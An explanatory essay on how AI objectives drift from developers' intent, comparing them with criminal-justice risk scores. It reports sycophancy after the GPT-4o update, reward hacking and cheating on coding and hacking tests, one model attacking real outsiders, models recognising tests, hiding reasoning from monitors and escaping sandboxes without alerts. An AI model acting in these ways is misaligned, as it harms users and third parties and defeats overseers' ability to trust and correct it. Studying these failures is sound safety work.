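Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, and pastes in the business plan. The chatbot could congratulate her on backing a friend, or it could warn her that the plan leaves out the rent. The developer wants it to warn her.

The developer first writes a specification of how the model should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. A specification can include a rule against flattering people, but it can't list every conversation in which flattery would do damage, so its wording is already a proxy for what the developer intended.

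OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage of training. The company takes a base model, which has already learned from a large body of text, and trains it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. The proxy here is the writer's idea of a good answer. If the writers tend to overlook missing costs, the model will learn to overlook them too.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's software rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Many of the ratings are based on comparisons between two answers, made by people or language models following written instructions. Developers like comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score each one consistently. But a human rater may spend only a few minutes on a pair and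 never learns how the advice worked out, so the comparison records which answer looked better.

Raters can't read everything a model writes during training. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>:

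P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training fits the scores to the choices raters made. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer the congratulations, but the reward model initially scores the warning one point higher. The model then gives each of those 73 choices a 27% chance, and the penalty for each is the negative logarithm of that chance, about 1.31. Training shifts the scores until the congratulations are one point ahead. The penalty for each of the 73 choices is then 0.31, and the total penalty is at its minimum. The reward model now accurately predicts the raters' preferences, and the chatbot will learn to congratulate people.

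A reward model can also be accurate on the kinds of answers raters saw but wrong about unusual ones. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, so it tends to lead to unusual answers that the reward model scores too high.

For some tasks, developers don't need raters. A coding task can come with tests that the finished program has to pass, and the training software runs them. Passing the tests is often a better proxy for a working program than a rater's impression, but the tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought to check.

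Finally, the developer must decide whether to release the model. OpenAI runs each candidate through sets of test questions, which it calls "a proxy for how useful our model is". Experts also try the model by hand, staff check its safety, and an A/B test compares the reactions of a small number of its users with those of people using the old model. Each check can stop the release of a bad model only if it measures what is wrong with that model.

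### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was a main model in ChatGPT and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model exploits quirks in its evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers.

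OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, dated 2 May, described the training in more detail. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

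This can happen without anyone making a signal worse. Suppose the primary signal and the thumbs signal each score the two answers about the restaurant.

| Invented scores | Warning about the rent | Congratulations |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Thumbs signal | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Total with 30% of the weight on thumbs | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Total with 40% of the weight on thumbs | 1.6 | 1.8 |

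The ranking of the two answers reverses once the thumbs signal gets more than a third of the weight. A developer who looked at each signal separately would see nothing wrong. In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't give the real weights or say what the primary signal measured.

Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the updated model, and its results on the standard evaluations looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their impressions against users' positive reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

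The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on what users liked at the time, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. In effect, OpenAI gave the A/B test more weight than the testers' impressions, which were vaguer evidence but came from people comparing the model with the Model Spec, a document that discourages sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem in early use. It changed the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give testers' judgement more weight. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to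 another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had found more content flags.

These explanations come from OpenAI, the company that made the mistake, and the second was an "early assessment". OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

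### Satisfaction and time spent

One of OpenAI's planned fixes was to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This is probably an improvement, since someone who loses money on a restaurant may later resent the advice. But long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, because people can be happy for months with a chatbot that never disagrees with them.

Engagement can also influence which model OpenAI releases. The company says "usage patterns" are among the things it examines in A/B tests. Heavier use can therefore help a model get released even if no reward signal measures time spent or messages sent.

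In September 2025 OpenAI added a "No other objectives" section to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the section commits the company to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That rules out keeping people talking for its own sake, but OpenAI decides which time is beneficial. An October revision discouraged language that could make people emotionally reliant on the chatbot, which is a clearer limit because it may reduce how much people use it.

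Habits that encourage use can appear anyway. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut "teaser-style phrasing", such as telling users they'll never believe something. Such phrasing invites another message. OpenAI didn't say in the release notes where the habit came from. Raters or users may have rewarded it, or the model may have learned it from the web, where such phrases are common.

### Passing the test without doing the task

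A model is reward hacking when it earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. Sycophancy is one form, but coding tasks give clearer evidence of reward hacking because researchers can often check whether a program that passed its tests actually solved the problem.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows reward hacking appearing during training. The researchers tracked a "true reward" for models that could also raise their recorded reward by cheating. Cheating set in as the true reward stopped rising in two of the models they describe, and as it fell in two others. A developer who saw only the recorded reward could have mistaken this period for progress.

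Models also look for shortcuts after training is finished. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult repairs from large public software projects, including Linux. Gui cut off internet access and removed the later versions of the code that contained the published repairs. Nearly every model searched for the published repair anyway, usually after its own attempt had stalled. Models rarely did this on easy problems.

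Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. The pattern fits that explanation, but Gui observed the finished models, not their training. Some of the searches Gui counts, such as looking through installed software, could have an innocent purpose.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden in a simulated network while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any step outside the rules or the scope of the task as cheating. AISI ran each of five models 475 times. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Two Anthropic models had lower rates, 9.1% for Claude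 Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

An automated monitor found these attempts and may have missed others. Staff also read the transcripts, so AISI believes cheating hasn't inflated its published results. In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

Cheating can make a capability test almost useless. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from the same runs. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time.

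| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

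The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which used coding tasks that no one could pass honestly, stronger models generally cheated more. But in *EvilGenie* (2025), Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its older ones on a fixed set of problems. The researchers couldn't rule out that the cheating had only moved to harder tasks, and Gui's results make that plausible. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

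Some violations are not deliberate. *EvilGenie* found that models cheated far more on ambiguous problems, where they may have misunderstood the task. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and some may have believed the rules allowed it. This makes the behaviour less sinister, but the user still gets a program that doesn't work.

### Objectives that developers change in public

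Developers also change objectives openly. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. It put the text of the next major version, released in February 2025, in the public domain and the source in a public repository, so anyone can compare versions. OpenAI's release notes are the source for most of the later changes in the table.

| Date | Change to the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Brings fixed rules into the "chain of command", which ranks instructions from different sources |
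| September 2025 | Puts rules that nobody can override in their own top level; adds limits for models that act on a user's behalf; adds "No other objectives" |
| October 2025 | Extends advice on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania; discourages emotional reliance |
| December 2025 | Adds principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Clarifies how to handle false premises and relationships with teenagers; asks models to be clear about their limits |

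Most of these revisions add concerns that earlier versions covered briefly or not at all. They reflect changes in how people use the models as much as changes in values. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had realised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

Anthropic changed the form of its constitution more than OpenAI changed the Model Spec. The 2023 version was a list of short principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, that a model applied when criticising and comparing answers. The January 2026 version is a long essay in which Anthropic explains its reasons to Claude and asks it to put broad safety first, which includes not undermining human oversight. Anthropic hopes Claude will hold good values as its own. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and doesn't want its models to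 pursue it autonomously.

Revising a model's written specification doesn't by itself change what the model does, just as a new brochure wouldn't change Alder County's bail score. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so the document covers both what its models already do and what OpenAI hopes to train them to do. OpenAI also admits that training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec.

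### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read the specifications and test the released models against them. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios, and its own results show newer models complying more often. OpenAI attributes most of the increase to real improvement and a small part to judging older models by rules that came after them.

Outsiders can't see most of the training process that connects the published text to the model. OpenAI deliberately left the training recipe out of the Model Spec, and the public documents don't include the raters' full instructions or how much each reward signal counts. This matters most for promises such as "No other objectives". Testers can catch a chatbot begging a user to stay, but they can't tell from its answers whether the company chose that version of the model because people used it more.

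Evaluators with special access can learn more about a model, but the developer sets the terms. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI reviewed METR's findings before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. It also said an ordinary test before release can't show whether training has taught a model to evade monitoring. Finding that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

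### A changed objective, an acquired aim and a lost instruction

Suppose a coding agent, a model that works through a task by itself, deletes a test that its program keeps failing. The developer may have changed the objective, for example by giving more weight to speed and less to care. Anyone who could compare the old and new reward weights would see the change. The GPT-4o update was a change of this kind, since OpenAI altered the reward signals, though it didn't intend the result.

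The developer may instead have wanted working programs all along, while the model learned in training to get passing results by any means. The model would then have an aim that differs from the developer's. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Such an aim is harder to establish than a change of weights, because a model that deletes tests in one kind of task may have only a narrow habit. Researchers would need to see it pursue passing results in quite different settings before concluding that it has an aim.

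The third possibility is that the agent lost an instruction. The user may have told it six hours earlier to leave the tests alone. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenAI says one of its coding models works across several of these windows by "compaction", or condensing what came before. If the condensed version omits the instruction about tests, the agent may competently pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal drift.

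The remedies also differ. If the developer changed the objective, it can restore the old weights. If the model acquired a different aim, the developer must change the training environment. If the agent lost the instruction, repeating it may be enough. A fairly simple check is to give a fresh copy of the model the same half-finished program and the original instructions. If the fresh copy leaves the test alone, the long task probably caused the problem. Only the change of objective is drift in the sense used for risk scores, because the lost instruction affects one task and the acquired aim may have been there since the model's release.

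### Models that recognise tests

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a defendant's past arrests stay the same when an agency validates its risk score. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months, leading Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

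AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Anthropic has used tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for signs that the model acts on this possibility rather than only considering it. By its measure, awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic didn't report whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

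How well a test predicts a model's behaviour in use depends on the size of that effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as likely tests and 20% of the others. If it classifies 96% of an evaluator's scenarios as likely tests, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in about 1.8% of them. If it classifies only 10% of real conversations that way, users will see misbehaviour in about 18%. Adding more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error, just as validating a risk score against more arrest data wouldn't reveal the error in the score.

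A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network but left it connected to the internet. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it tried to attack outsiders by tampering with software they relied on.

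In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about the test can't be the whole explanation. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

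Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour. It said it might worry more about a model that misbehaved much less. That worry is reasonable only if evaluators have other evidence to tell an honest model from one that hides its misbehaviour, since otherwise no result could count in a model's favour.

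The most useful other evidence has been the reasoning that models write down as they work, but this reasoning is becoming less complete. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than expected. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

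Monitors that see only a model's actions can also miss escapes. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model was tested without its usual safeguards, and it still refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

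## Does the history of risk scores carry over to AI objectives?

Designers of risk scores and developers of AI systems both build objectives from what they can measure. An argument that the history of the scores tells us what to expect of AI might run as follows:

1. Institutions take their targets from what they already record.
2. Checks that use the same records don't expose the gap between a target and its purpose.
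3. Officials find new uses for a score faster than anyone revises its target.
4. AI developers are in a similar position.
5. So AI objectives will tend to settle on what is cheap to record, and the developers' own measures won't reveal it.

The argument can fail because the history is wrong or because AI is different.

Other authors have linked the two fields. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) covers parole scores and COMPAS alongside AI systems that learn from rewards. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, argue that most current AI approaches optimise metrics, which often leads to gaming and a short-term focus. They add that the problem is older than AI, but AI can be unusually efficient at causing it.

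Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the most detailed case in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that predict an individual's future with machine learning and base decisions about the person on the prediction. They identified 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and examined eight, including COMPAS. In all eight, they found evidence of the same seven flaws, including a mismatch between what the system predicts and what the developer cares about. They concluded that people should presume such systems illegitimate until developers justify them. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they make the milder claim that these systems fail by their own standards.

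### Institutions take targets from their own records

The history of risk scores supports this premise. Burgess counted parole violations because the files contained them, and the Justice Department kept arrests for PATTERN because half of its conviction data was missing. The pattern extends beyond the courts. On their project page, Wang and colleagues list what each of eight systems is meant to predict beside what it does predict. One tool is meant to identify likely dropouts, but some colleges have it predict whether a student will still be enrolled next autumn. A lender's tool judges creditworthiness by repayment or future salary.

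The same list shows that the gap between a recorded target and the intended one can be small. A life insurer's tool predicts deaths and lapsed policies, which are close to what an insurer cares about. Designers can also create new records if they are willing to pay for them. The Gluecks traced 510 men for five years, and VRAG's developers had assistants judge violent incidents that had never led to charges.

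AI developers create new records all the time. They pay people to compare answers, and YouTube surveys its viewers. The premise therefore holds for AI only in a weaker form, that developers choose what they can record cheaply. Collecting raters' preferences, for example, costs less than measuring the long-term effects of advice.

### Checks on the same records miss the gap

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a short proof of why the choice of record matters so much. Take everyone whose files contain the same facts, and let *q* be the share who have the recorded outcome. A forecaster gives each of them the same probability *p*. If we penalise each forecast by its squared distance from what happened (1 or 0), the average penalty is

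q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p = q, so the best possible forecast is the recorded rate. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because choosing the measure determines which method will score best.

Suppose 100 people have identical files. Within two years, police arrest 30 of them, and 10 of the 100 injure someone. A score gives each person a 30% risk of arrest. An experienced officer who is thinking about injuries says 10%.

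| Average penalty (invented figures, lower is better) | Judged by arrests | Judged by injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Score, 30% | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Officer, 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The score wins on arrests and the officer wins on injuries, though neither has changed a forecast.

Researchers usually have only something like the first column. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of tools used on people leaving secure hospitals. In 47 of them, the measure of violence was mostly new offences or recidivism. Only three used reports from the patients or from people who knew them.

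Even careful writers can mistake a recorded violation for a crime. Recht says that only one of the 68 men with Burgess's highest scores ever committed another crime. Burgess's table lists that man as a minor violator, a category that in Minnesota included buying a car without permission.

This premise is arguably close to a truism, since the errors in a measurement can't be found from that measurement alone. The practical question is whether a second record exists and whether anyone looks at it. The hospital in Obermeyer's study had patients' diagnoses, which exposed the gap quickly. Das and Butts suggest that evaluators of justice programmes should collect data directly from neighbourhood residents and local organisations.

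Another reply is to use several measures at once. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, a 2025 paper on comparing AI models with brains, answers worries about Goodhart's law by arguing that pursuing the measures used in this field hasn't spoiled them, and that researchers commonly use more than one. But it also raises the possibility that the measures' agreement means little, because they could all be picking up the wrong features. Several measures can also miss the same problem, as OpenAI's release evaluations for the GPT-4o update missed the model's flattery.

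The premise that developers need some other kind of evidence to find a gap is well supported in both fields, but it doesn't establish that a gap exists.

### Scores compared with unaided judgement

A score with a flawed target may still be better than no score. In *Preventive Justice*, Slobogin (2021) defends risk scores by arguing that judges and parole boards without them may well be worse on every count that critics raise. He wants to use scores to reduce the number of people in prison, by releasing prisoners at the end of a minimum sentence unless a score shows a high risk of violent crime.

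The evidence for scores goes back to Burgess, who compared his method with two prison psychiatrists. According to Recht, 85% of the men the first psychiatrist expected to succeed on parole did succeed, and 30% of those expected to violate did violate. The figures were 80% and 51% for the second psychiatrist, and 86% and 51% for Burgess's score. The score also gave a forecast for everyone, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". In a 2000 review of 136 such comparisons in many fields, formulas were clearly more accurate in 46% and human experts in under 6%, with little difference in the rest.

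A 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid seems to suggest the opposite. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted rearrest correctly in about 62% of cases, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Slobogin replies that the study made its participants behave like formulas. They saw only a few facts about each defendant, all of them good predictors, and learned after every answer whether they were right. Judges almost never get such feedback. In a follow-up study, people who got no feedback did much worse than a statistical tool, and people who read fuller descriptions did barely better than chance.

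Much of the older evidence comparing risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement was weak. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) examined earlier reviews and found that 89% of the underlying studies had serious flaws. Many hadn't tested anyone's judgement of risk and had used legal or administrative decisions instead. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) pooled 31 studies that compared the two directly, with 169 results from 45,673 judgements. Tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement. The advantage remained after the researchers allowed for flaws in the studies, and it held across different ways of measuring the outcome.

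This is strong evidence that scores predict recorded offences better than unaided people do, but the scores can still be wrong about most of the people they flag. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* cites a 2012 review of 73 samples, in which only 41% of the people whom violence tools rated high risk went on to offend violently. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* warns against excessive optimism about tools and notes that false positives discredited clinicians' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. A tool that is wrong about 59% of the people it flags is open to the same complaint.

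The results also don't show who is better at predicting harm that is never recorded. Slobogin partly accepts this point. He concedes that arrests for minor crimes are a racially skewed target, and he would predict violent crime instead. He argues that even a high risk of a misdemeanour can't justify holding someone beyond the minimum sentence.

Even without a risk score, a judge who worries about public blame is also responding to what gets recorded. Slobogin points out that a mistaken release is much more likely to come to light than a mistaken detention. In one study he cites, judges agreed with 84% of a pretrial tool's recommendations to detain but only 47% of its recommendations to release.

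Das and Butts read the 2025 analysis as suggesting that tools may complement professional judgement but never replace it. Slobogin would give judgement a smaller role, citing several studies, one of 3,646 offenders, in which officers made forecasts less accurate by adjusting them. He therefore wants courts to accept a good score unless the case is very unusual, while Wang and colleagues want developers to justify a system before anyone uses it. But Slobogin also requires a score to answer the legal question and to pass validation in a similar population, and Wang and colleagues allow that a system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, which brings the two positions closer.

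None of this refutes the argument about AI, because a target can be better than a judge's intuition and still miss much of the harm. Defenders of AI objectives also can't rely on the evidence for scores. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made the classic case for formulas, limited that case to questions with a short list of possible outcomes. Recht notes that Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, which make up much of what people ask chatbots.

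### New uses and revised targets

Louisiana used TIGER scores to bar people from parole, and Wisconsin judges used COMPAS at sentencing. Wang and colleagues report that courts across the United States also use the Ohio Risk Assessment System, a tool built from a small sample in Ohio. In some places that use the PSA, violent recidivism is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool. A cut-off based on those data will lead courts there to detain too many people.

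Something similar happened in medicine. In 2017 the company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it over the next five years. A 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63. After news coverage, Epic stopped selling the version designed for all hospitals.

But these cases may be unusually bad. Wang and colleagues drew their list of flaws from past controversies and chose well-documented systems with serious consequences. Systems that cause trouble tend to attract more study, as COMPAS did. More than 200 risk tools were in use by 2020, so we can't infer from a handful of notorious ones how often officials use a score beyond its original purpose.

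Risk scores are often used for purposes beyond what they were built to predict, but there are exceptions. A narrow purpose written into law can prevent it, as with New York's bail score, whose target has stayed the same since 1961 and still matches the purpose of bail in state law. Pennsylvania's commission also revised its target before any judge used the tool.

Retraining mainly corrects outdated forecasts, so AI developers' ability to retrain a model in weeks weakens the premise less than it seems to. Recht contrasts technology companies, which constantly retrain their systems, with medicine, where a risk score may stay the same for decades although it stops working well within years. If a company retrained a model every night on users' thumbs-up ratings, the model would get better at predicting those ratings, but they would be no better as a measure of good advice.

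Developers can also quickly undo a bad change of target, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. But people find new uses for a chatbot quickly too, such as asking for deeply personal advice, because they don't need anyone's permission. It is still unclear whether developers revise their objectives faster than people find new uses for their models.

### How similar AI developers are

Wang and colleagues' case against predictive optimization doesn't directly cover chatbots, because it excludes systems that learn to imitate human judgements, such as software trained on teachers' essay grades. A reward model trained on raters' choices is more like the essay grader than like COMPAS. But they also say that such systems inherit most of the faults of the people they imitate. If doctors can't see a sign of disease in a scan and label the scan healthy, a model trained on their labels will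 learn to miss that sign too. Likewise, a reward model will learn to miss what its raters can't see.

A deeper difference is that a risk score only makes a forecast, while training pushes a language model to raise its reward. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 possible answers to a question, 990 of them sensibly, but gives the highest scores to ten flattering answers. An error rate of 1% would be excellent for a forecast, but a chatbot trained on these scores may end up giving one of those ten answers nearly every time.

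This makes the history of risk scores too reassuring a guide to AI. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns of a related effect in research on AI explanations, where a measure can be valid for the first systems that researchers test but "wear off" once they build new systems mainly to score well on it. The harm isn't inevitable, and Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* treats it as depending on particular conditions. In the example above, the damage depends on the reward model making its errors at the top of the range. If it had wrongly given the ten flattering answers low scores, training would have steered the chatbot away from them.

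Developers of language models have another advantage, because a model can read a specification and often work out its intended meaning, whereas COMPAS can't read a sentencing statute. Developers can also have a model rate answers against written rules, including rules about things nobody has ever counted. This weakens the analogy more than anything else, because a developer with a clear purpose can state it directly.

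But developers still have to turn those rules into ratings, and a model that understands a rule may not follow it. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, some models cheated and then said, when asked, that their cheating was wrong.

Like the designers of risk scores, AI developers depend on proxies. But they have better ways to express what they want, and they train systems that can exploit a proxy's errors. These differences weaken the premise that the two groups are in similar positions, but don't refute it.

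### Whether developers would notice

If the conclusion is right, developers' own measures will miss the gap. In the GPT-4o case, this held only until the release, because OpenAI could see the problem within days of the update reaching users. Training may make the gap easier to notice because it can turn a rare error into a common one. A parole score that misjudges one type of prisoner is unlikely to attract as much attention so quickly.

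*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports a talk in which Rachel Thomas recommended combining metrics with qualitative information. This is sensible advice, but developers also have to act on the information. OpenAI, for example, launched the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

It is unclear whether developers would generally notice a fault, and the answer probably depends on the fault. Users are much more likely to complain about a program that doesn't run than about bad advice that pleases them, and the effects of bad advice may take years to appear. If the woman who asked about her friend's restaurant loses her savings two years later, the developer may have a record of her thumbs-up but probably won't know about the loss.
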